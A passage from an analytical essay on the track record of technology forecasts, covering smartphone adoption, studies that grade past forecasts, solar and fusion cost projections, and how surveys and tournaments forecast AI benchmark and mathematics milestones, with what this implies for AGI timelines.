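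These figures seem to support the popular claim, made, for instance, in the World Economic Forum's *A brief history of technology* (2018), that adoption keeps getting faster. But the products differ in cost and in the infrastructure they needed. Andrew Odlyzko, in *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet*, says that basic telephone service in New York cost about $20 a month in 1900, half the average household's income. Telephone companies also had to run a wire to every home, which *Smart Phones and Tablets Might Be Spreading Faster Than Any Technologies* (2012) gives as a likely reason that telephones and electricity spread slowly. Smartphones used existing networks and replaced a phone that most buyers already had.

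Smartphone adoption also began at an ordinary pace and was exceptionally fast only in the middle of its curve. PhoneArena's *U.S. smartphone adoption is faster than any other major technology shift* reports that smartphones took about eight years to reach 10% of Americans, slower than radio and a bit faster than PCs.

Handheld devices that sent data disappointed people for years. In a 1993 Los Angeles Times article, McCaw's chief operating officer predicted that "data devices will be exploding", but they sold poorly for the rest of the decade. According to RCR Wireless' *#TBT*, analysts in January 2001 still expected a sudden surge in wireless data, with 600 million users within five years. Phone companies spent heavily on licences for it, and by about 2003 strategy+business was describing an industry in trouble. Odlyzko, writing around 2000, sensibly expected voice calls to bring in most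 of the revenue for most of the next decade.

So the speed of the smartphone depends on when one starts counting. Half of Americans had one five years after the iPhone went on sale, but nineteen years after the handheld devices of 1993, and 65 years after AT&T's engineers thought of dividing a city into cells. A person who counts from 2007 will call it one of the fastest technologies ever, while a sceptic in 2003 could have put it on a list of overhyped ones. (Nobody draws an adoption curve for the Newton, either. Comparisons like these leave out products that never caught on.)

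### Which AI forecasts the case bears on

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes *invention*, the development of new AI methods, from *innovation*, the making of products that use them. *Adoption* is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider spread of its use. Flight in 1903 and AlphaFold in 2020 were inventions in this sense. The smartphone forecasts were about adoption and diffusion, and the forecasters already had a working product to look at.

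The smartphone case is relevant to forecasts of how many people and firms will use AI, how it will affect jobs, and how soon it will affect economic growth. It is of very little use for predicting when AI will match people across most cognitive work, because low prices and good networks can spread an existing technology quickly but can't supply any ideas still missing.

There are two exceptions. First, some people define AGI by its economic effects, for example as AI that *has* automated most paid work, so their forecasts include adoption. Second, if AI products spread quickly, the revenue can pay for more research, which may bring the invention of AGI forward. The size of that effect depends on how much money would have gone into research anyway, which we can't determine from phone sales.

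Even for adoption, the smartphone may be the wrong comparison. A person can buy one and use it the same day without anyone else having to change. Factory electrification was slower. The Knight essay cites Paul David's finding that the productivity gains from electricity took nearly forty years to appear after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. The essay predicts similar delays for most uses of AI, and some people also use this view to argue for long AGI timelines. Private use of a chatbot looks more like smartphone adoption, while use inside a company looks more like factory electrification. An AI that could take over a whole job without the firm rearranging anything would be somewhere in between.

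### How widely people use generative AI

Measures of adoption can differ widely, as they do for generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. The Knight essay discusses an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product. PCs had reached only 20% within three years.

Having tried a product is a weak measure of adoption, though, because it counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as someone who works with it all day. In the same survey, generative AI accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the gain by the share of hours shows that the estimate assumes an hour of use yields about a quarter of an hour's extra output.

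These numbers are more than two years old, and use has grown since, so they are a poor guide to current levels, but the gaps between them are more informative. A forecast that "half of adults will use AI by next year" could come true while those adults used AI for a few percent of their work, and a company's profits might rise by less than its productivity, since competition can lead it to pass the savings on to customers.

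Another problem with the comparison to PCs is that PCs were expensive, so people who bought one generally meant to use it, whereas trying a chatbot can be free. According to the Knight essay, if we counted hours of use instead of users, generative AI might have spread much more slowly than the PC did.

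## How often technologies arrive early: studies of many forecasts

The cases so far are famous because they surprised people, so they can't show how common such surprises are. Since the 1970s, researchers have checked large collections of forecasts several times, mostly to learn which forecasting methods work. Their results put a rough limit on how often technologies arrive early, although some of their scoring rules hide early arrivals completely.

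### Forecasts judged at a deadline

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions made by Americans in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Specialists were no more accurate in their own fields than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so sceptics who expect no change have no general advantage.

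In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" By their average grades, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate, as Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The best-rated forecasts included cheap long-distance communication and the use of computers throughout business, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

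Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates in their main list of a hundred. They separately listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, some with chances as high as about 83%, so they must have thought the main hundred were even more likely. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he admits that the book is ambiguous about how far they meant to predict anything.

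Accuracy varied a lot by field. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. He thinks this is because computing and communications equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Kay (1998), discussing the Hudson Institute's forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be*, says that extending past trends from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* also treats computers and wireless telephony as exceptions to the general rule that forecasts are too optimistic.

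Forecasts of military technology did much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists then judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, as a fully tested system, a product on sale or something in at least experimental use. With partial credit allowed, the average score was 0.76. It was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. (The list contains both a forecast that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and a forecast that there would be no laser weapons on aircraft at all, so a perfect score was never possible.)

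Deadlines are a poor way to look for early arrivals, because a forecast that a technology will appear by 2020 is marked correct whether it appears in 2001 or 2019. Kott and Perconti also point out that they didn't count technologies that appeared without being forecast. Those are the most complete surprises, and a study that starts from a list of forecasts will always miss them.

Grading also depends on judgement. The programmer Dan Luu graded the well-known futurists on a Wikipedia list, and scored Ray Kurzweil at 7%, Michio Kaku at 3% and Patrick Dixon at 10%. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86%, but Luu reached 7% using the same list of predictions that one of them had cited. A common fault was rounding up. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and would gain more than a year every year within a decade. By Luu's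 figures, the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

Luu found people with better records, including the programmer Steve Yegge at 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%, but picked them from memory, so their scores are much weaker evidence. Caplan mostly bet against other people's bad predictions.

### Forecasts judged on timing

A study can find early arrivals only if it records when each event happened, as *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) did. It counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003, which is a lateness ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. Most of the vaccine forecasts, AlQuraishi's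 forecast for AlphaFold and the early forecasts for mobile phones would have failed by this rule because the events came too soon.

Kott and Perconti give the resulting success rates as 38 to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. These rates are far lower than their own 0.76, but the rules differ too much to compare the figures.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it. If forecasters were mainly promoters, we would expect them to underestimate it more often. Expert judgement was the best method for predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best for predicting when.

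Carie Mullins, one of the authors, had by then extended the work for the US Defense Department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the team collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend again did best, and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones.

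The most useful study for AGI timelines is Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which covers only forecasts at least ten years ahead. Its 769 forecasts come from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by organisations such as the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. The team could check 435 of them, and 152 (35%) succeeded under the 30% rule. Of the 128 forecasts about technology, 37% succeeded. The others concerned population, the economy, energy and other subjects. Unlike the earlier work, this study found no loss of accuracy at longer ranges. This may be partly because the permitted error grows with the range, so a forecast thirty years ahead can be nine years out and still succeed.

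Forecasts from numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those from expert panels 16%. Mullins estimates that random guessing would succeed 21% of the time, and concludes that every method beat it. But the statistical test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, and not finding this for expert panels is weak support for concluding that they were better.

| Study | Forecasts | How they were scored | Share that succeeded | Early or late? |
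|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Eight judges, on whether each had happened | About 45% | The rule can't show it |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | Up to ten judges, on whether each existed | 76%, with partial credit | The rule can't show it |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | Within 30% of the forecast wait | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | Equally often |
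| Mullins | 435 forecasts at least ten years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast wait | 35% | Equally often, among events that happened |

### Why the timing errors look balanced

Mullins reports that long-term forecasts are equally likely to put an event too early or too late. Without the qualification in the last row of the table, this would mean that early arrivals are as common as late ones, which would strongly support the reply to the argument from past hype.

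After removing 12 extreme cases, the team had 423 forecasts. It could calculate a timing error for the 236 whose events had happened. Most of the other 187 predicted events that hadn't happened, though some were failed forecasts that things would stay as they were. An event that still hasn't happened is late or will never happen, but without a date it can't shift the average toward "late". The balance between early and late arrivals therefore covers only the technologies and trends that did arrive.

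The published totals allow a rough count of early arrivals. Of the 236 events that happened, 152 came within the permitted window, which leaves 84 outside it. If those split evenly between too early and too late, the share of all forecasts that were beaten by more than 30% of the wait is

(84 ÷ 2) ÷ 423 ≈ 10%

Even if all 84 had come early, the early share would be only 20%. Late or missing events make up (187 + 42) ÷ 423, or 54%, and outnumber the early ones by more than five to one.

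The true share of early arrivals may be below 10%, because some of the technologies counted as early already existed when the forecasts were made. Of the 12 extreme cases that the team set aside, nine had come before their forecast dates, and five of those nine had already happened when the forecaster wrote. In 1964, for example, experts at the RAND Corporation predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984. The researchers matched this to the bazooka of 1942, though the experts presumably meant something else. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, gives the example of a 1975 document that said which antennas NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the forecast was recorded as a 13-year error.

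The team added to the problem when they read "by 2000" as a prediction that the event would happen in exactly 2000. If it happened in 1980, they counted it as a failed forecast and an early arrival, even though the forecaster had been right.

Only four in nine of the extreme cases were genuine early arrivals. If the same were true of all 42 estimated early arrivals, their share would fall from 10% to about 4%. This correction is crude, because extreme errors are the most likely to come from a misreading, but it suggests that 10% is more likely too high than too low.

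The experts on the RAND panel made both kinds of error, expecting too many things to happen and dating the things that did happen too late. Of the 58 forecasts that remained after the exclusions, only 19 had come true at any date, but the typical one of those 19 had come true six years sooner than the experts expected. This pattern is partly an illusion, because an invention that takes eighty years can't yet appear among the successes. Still, someone could cite the 19 to argue that experts are too pessimistic, or the other 39 to argue that they are too optimistic.

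### Solar power and fusion

The cost of solar power is the best-measured example of excessive pessimism, because analysts record it every year and nobody has to judge whether a predicted event has happened. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the large models that inform climate policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year.

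When a cost falls at a steady rate, the lateness ratio is easy to work out. If the forecast is a yearly fall of f and the actual fall is a, then

lateness ratio = ln(1 − f) / ln(1 − a)

For the average projection this ratio is 0.16, so the product took less than two years to reach the cost that modellers expected after ten. Even the fastest projection has a ratio of 0.38. These errors are as large as those in the early forecasts for mobile phones, even though the product was already on sale and had been getting cheaper for decades.

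A much simpler method does better. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) models the logarithm of a technology's cost as falling by the same average amount each year, apart from random shocks that partly carry over into the next year. The average comes from the past record, and the size of past shocks determines how wide the forecast range should be. For solar modules, the method implied that costs would probably keep falling by roughly 10% a year. Applied to whole solar systems from 2010, that rate would have given a ratio of about 0.65. The forecast decline would still have been too slow, but far closer than the policy models' forecasts.

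Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested simple models of this sort against experts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. For six energy technologies, they compared the models' forecasts and experts' earlier probabilistic forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The models' central estimates were closer, and their ranges were much more likely to contain the actual cost. The experts' ranges were both too narrow and centred on the wrong values. But all the methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

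Like the vaccine forecasts, the solar projections count as roughly one case, because the models share assumptions and none predicted the boom in manufacturing and government support. Solar power is also famous among forecasters because the projections were so far off.

Fusion power has taken longer than forecast. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers delivered to it. If that counts as arrival, the wait was 67 years instead of 20, a ratio of about 3.4. No fusion plant sells electricity yet, so the wait for a usable product is already longer.

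The solar forecasts were about the price of a product that factories were already making by the million, whereas Bhabha was forecasting a first demonstration, as most AGI timelines do. The price of computing power, one of the things AI developers need, behaves more like the price of solar panels. A forecaster may therefore have good reason to extend the trend in computing prices but no reliable way to date the arrival of AGI, which cheaper computing is supposed to bring about.

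### How lists of famous cases mislead

When people estimate the base rate from examples that come to mind, the first cases they leave out tend to be promised technologies that have not yet arrived, which were also missing from the timing errors. Leaving them out makes technology seem faster than it is.

People also forget the doubters who were right. When an invention works, people look up the expert who called it impossible, but when one doesn't appear, there is no particular day on which anyone would look up who had doubted it. Mullins collected a correct forecast that fusion wouldn't be a significant source of energy in 2000, and it has not become a famous quotation. It was also handled badly in the study, since Mullins states that the data contain no forecasts that an event would *not* happen, but Muehlhauser found this one among them. Muehlhauser also notes that the scoring treated many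 forecasts of this general kind as predictions of a date and gave them a timing error of zero.

A sceptic's list of disappointments has the opposite selection bias. It tends to omit promoted technologies that worked, because they become ordinary and people stop thinking of them as hype. Kahn and Wiener were enthusiastic about direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and this was among their best-rated forecasts, but hardly anyone would now cite satellite television as a promise kept.

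An invented example shows how much selective memory matters. Suppose 200 technologies have a forecast on record, and 20 of them, or 10%, came early. An enthusiast remembers 10 of the early ones and 9 of the rest, so about half of the technologies the enthusiast remembers came early. A sceptic remembers 1 of the early ones and 45 of the rest, so only about 2% of the technologies the sceptic remembers came early.

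| | Came early | On time, late or never | Share that came early |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 technologies | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| The enthusiast's list | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| The sceptic's list | 1 | 45 | 2% |

Both lists are accurate in the sense that every case on them is real. The general rule is

odds of "early" on the list = true odds × (a / b)

where a is the chance that an early case gets onto the list and b is the chance for any other case. For the enthusiast, a/b is 10, which turns true odds of 1 to 9 into 10 to 9.

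Nobody knows a/b, so we can't use the rule to work out the true share of early arrivals from the list. If early cases were only twice as memorable as others, the enthusiast's 19 examples would imply a true share of 36% instead of 10%. Adding more famous examples wouldn't help, because they would be selected in the same way.

Large samples have a weaker form of the same problem. Muehlhauser chose the source documents for the 2018 study partly because their authors seemed careful. The researchers could not check 326 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess. Forecasts about technologies that never became important are probably harder to check, which would make the published success rates too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

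### The base rate, and how far it applies to AGI

The best available estimate is that about one in ten forecast events happens much earlier than predicted, with a lateness ratio below 0.7. The 2018 data are consistent with a share as low as about 4%, if many of the apparent cases are misreadings, or as high as about 20%. The share that happened early by any amount would be higher, up to 28% if half of the 236 dated events came before their forecast dates.

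Fye and colleagues' results could imply a much higher figure, but only on a generous reading. If 86% of their long-range forecasts failed, and the failures split evenly between early and late arrivals, 43% of the forecast events happened earlier than predicted. This assumes that every event in the sample eventually happened, whereas 44% of the forecasts in the later study, which used much the same method, had no arrival date.

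A rate of one in ten supports the weak form of the reply, that technologies sometimes arrive early. It is five times Kokotajlo's rough minimum of 2% for complete surprises, although he was counting something rarer. The strong form, that technologies arrive early so often that discounting for hype is a mistake, needs a higher rate. In the same data, more than half the forecasts were far too optimistic or were for technologies with no recorded arrival.

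The figure also doesn't carry over directly to an AGI timeline. Most of the forecasts in these studies said that something would happen, and the researchers generally dropped any that gave it only about an even chance. A forecaster's median date gives AGI an even chance of arriving by then, so a well-calibrated forecaster should expect it to come earlier half the time. The studies can't test calibration, because few of the original forecasters gave probabilities. They also include very few forecasts by doubters, and the people who put AGI in the 2080s are closer to doubters than to Kahn and Wiener.

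AGI forecasts share some features with the forecasts in the samples. They extend decades ahead, and many rest on expert opinion, which was the least successful of the widely used methods in the 2018 study. The finding that experts are better at predicting whether a technology will arrive than when is another reason for AGI timelines to span a wide range of dates.

Forecasts about computing did better than others in Albright, in Fye and colleagues, and in Kott and Perconti. Kay thought electronics was the only area where a person extending past trends would have expected too little. AGI would be a computing technology, so a forecaster could reasonably apply a smaller discount for hype than the full samples suggest. How much smaller depends on whether AGI develops like the technologies whose forecasts did well. If Albright is right, those forecasts did well because forecasters could see capability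 rising and cost falling steadily. AI has similar trends in computing power and in scores on particular tests, but no one knows what level on any of them corresponds to matching people across most cognitive work.

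## AI's own record against forecasts

Many forecasts about AI came with dates, so they can be tested in the same way as those for flight and the vaccines. The XPT is a good place to start because its organisers chose the questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers. This removes most of the selection bias that distorts lists of famous cases.

### The XPT questions that have come due

The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 that now have answers, on subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI. AI models did much better than expected on three standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International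 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to each outcome.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

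Participants had reason to forecast carefully, because the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded them for accuracy. The four results were far from independent, since the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would equal the lowest single figure, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters still did badly, but their errors count as one large surprise instead of four.

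The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year; the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times. These forecasters therefore weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Moving all their dates earlier would have improved their AI forecasts but made their climate forecasts worse.

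Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but even it did not clearly beat extending the trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, both of which suit simple rules. Still, Mullins found the same result for long-range forecasts, and the solar projections are another example.

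### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times on when machines will manage particular tasks. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 surveys as of June 2023. The 2016 forecasts, from 352 researchers, looked excellent. Of the tasks that had already happened or whose median forecast date had passed, six came earlier than that date and six later, and the researchers had correctly expected AI to write a high school history essay in 2023.

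The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and this time nine tasks came early and none late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of success so soon. They also predicted future dates for some things AI had already done. An AI program beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected that in 2027. A confusing question would not explain all of these errors, because ChatGPT managed five more of the tasks about three months after the survey closed, and the respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

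Alexander's explanation is that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable. They say a task that seems moderately hard is five to ten years away, whatever year they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half the shift we would see if people always gave the same number of years. On this view, the 2016 group's accuracy was partly luck, because five to ten years happened to be about right for many tasks. The 2022 respondents gave similar answers when the tasks were only months away.

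Timing depended heavily on the type of task. All six early arrivals on the 2016 list involved text, code, speech or images, while the late ones included folding laundry and several video games. The ratios below count calendar years from 2016. The last outcome comes from the 2026 mathematics described below, and Alexander graded the others.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Outcome | Lateness ratio, 2016 forecast |
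|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | 0.5 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 | 0.6 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | 1 |
| Win at top-level poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | 1 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 | Above 1.3 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 | Above 1.7 |
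| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 | 0.2 |

The researchers were also poor at ranking the tasks. The correlation between the order they expected in 2022 and the order in which things happened was only 0.1 to 0.2, and the task they thought would fall first was Angry Birds. (Games have since become less of a refuge for sceptics. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews a prediction that AI would probably not play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old that year. Claude Fable finished one of the games in June, in about 50 hours.)

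*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 2,778 researchers answered when AI Impacts ran the survey again in October 2023. Their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. A year earlier, the median had been 2060, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Changes in wording can't explain the 13-year shift, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all the questions as identical to the previous survey's. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and presumably caused most of the shift.

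*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* finds that participants underestimated scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had therefore underestimated how much ability a given amount of computing and research would produce.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts for a single year have sometimes been good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the best scores at the end of that year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. The only large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

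Longer-range forecasts did much worse. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP, a regular panel of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 33% at the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted.

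Another LEAP forecast was nearly reached while the survey was still open. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the longest software tasks that a model can finish 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. When the panel began answering on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and experts and superforecasters expected it to reach about 3.5 hours by December. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

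*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the widest comparison of forecasts by different groups. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it. Revenue, like test scores, rose faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

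Todd graded himself too. In August 2025 he predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026. He had been more bullish than most of the panel. (The respondents in Epoch AI's survey had expected 40% a full year before his target date, so it matters a good deal whom one asks.)

He attributes his errors to uncertainty about whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last, which often led him to put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. This hedge was sensible and resembles the adjustment that the argument from past hype recommends, but it made these forecasts worse.

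His other mistake was about the shape of the curve. Benchmark scores often rise along the same sort of S-curve as adoption, and a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model starts at 2%, and the odds of a right answer double every six months. After the first doubling it scores about 4%. Someone who keeps adding two points every six months will expect 20% after nine steps. But the odds by then are

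(2 ÷ 98) × 2⁹ ≈ 10.4

or about 10 to 1, which is a score of 91%. So "extend the trend" is only useful advice if one knows which quantity is changing steadily.

Todd's collection is weighted toward benchmarks and revenue, where the surprises were large. Most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no big effect on employment or economic output by now. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high. His ranking of the groups also doesn't always hold. In the spring 2026 survey, for example, superforecasters expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

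The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems have since probably matched those forecasters on the institute's own test, in line with Cowen's forecast.

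### Famous open problems in mathematics

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven questions, called the Millennium Prize Problems. People had solved one of them by the start of 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI resolved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, by showing that solutions can "blow up". On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 question about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. The next day, independent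 mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs.

Several people had put dates or probabilities on such results.

| Forecaster and source | Date of forecast | Forecast | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, in Todd | December 2024 | AI solves a problem of Millennium type in about 2054 | 0.06 |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Early 2025 | His company might be a year and a half from solving one | 1.1, if another company counts |
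| Todd | 2025 | 7% chance by December 2027 | No single date |
| LEAP experts and superforecasters | 2025 | About 20% chance by 2030, with official recognition | Still open |
| Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, in Williams | Shortly before the proof | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | Close to 0 |
| Superforecasters, in Williams | Autumn 2026 | 10% chance that a further Millennium problem falls by the end of the year | No single date |

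The researchers' forecast has one of the lowest ratios of any forecast checked against a dated outcome, and it easily passes the test for a fast-arrival case. The superforecasters' 10% is just as interesting because they gave it after the Navier–Stokes result, so seeing one of these problems solved hadn't made them expect another within months.

The LEAP forecast is easier to defend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster, therefore gave only a 2% chance of a solution by 2027. That will almost certainly prove a good forecast, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The one earlier prize took seven years from publication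 to recognition, and a similar delay now would run past 2030. Mayland gave a 40% chance for 2030, twice the panel's median, largely because he took Hassabis's remark seriously. That remark was the best evidence available, though a forecaster could have dismissed it as a promoter's boast.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters, but it required an AI to work independently and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. It is unclear how far AI worked alone. OpenAI's agents reached their Navier–Stokes result about 88 hours after launch, but the company launched them after hearing rumours that someone had already resolved two Millennium problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, describes the rival effort by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked with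 AI tools for almost a year before a breakthrough in August. Mathematicians may also have been about to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI. They are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier.

### Forecasts that were too optimistic

AI's promoters have a long record of overoptimistic predictions, including Herbert Simon's chess forecast and executives' promises about self-driving cars. The LEAP organisers estimate that driverless cars provided only 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and experts on the LEAP panel expected the share to be about 7% in 2027.

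The researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about folding laundry, a task most adults find easy. They expected a machine to do it as well as the best humans by about 2021, but in June 2023 none could. Mayland mentions Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do well at what people find hard and badly at what people find trivial. The 2016 results fit it closely. Respondents expected machines to master laundry 45 years before they produced publishable theorems, but the theorems came while laundry folding was overdue.

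Recent predictions have fared better than the old ones, but many have still failed. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 high-profile public predictions, of which five had come due by September 2026. Four failed: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fifth, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true, though the XPT superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance. Because the site chooses predictions for their prominence, its one-in-five success rate is not a base rate, and the sceptic's list of disappointments doesn't provide one either.

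Todd says company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Assuming that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. That is a lateness ratio of 1 to 3, which isn't small for this subject, since Simon's was 4. It looks small because a one-year delay matters less than a thirty-year one. *AI 2027*, a scenario of especially fast progress, did better. Todd says events have moved 70 to 90% as quickly as it described, which gives a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.4.

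Moving the promoters' dates later to discount for hype still makes them more accurate. The same adjustment would have made the superforecasters' and the researchers' dates less accurate, because those were already too late.

### From early benchmarks to early AGI

On this record, AI belongs among the fast-arrival cases for test scores and mathematics. It should count as a single case, like the vaccines, because nearly all the surprises came from the same few years of progress in the same kind of model. AlphaFold overlaps with this case. It is harder to say whether AGI will also come early.

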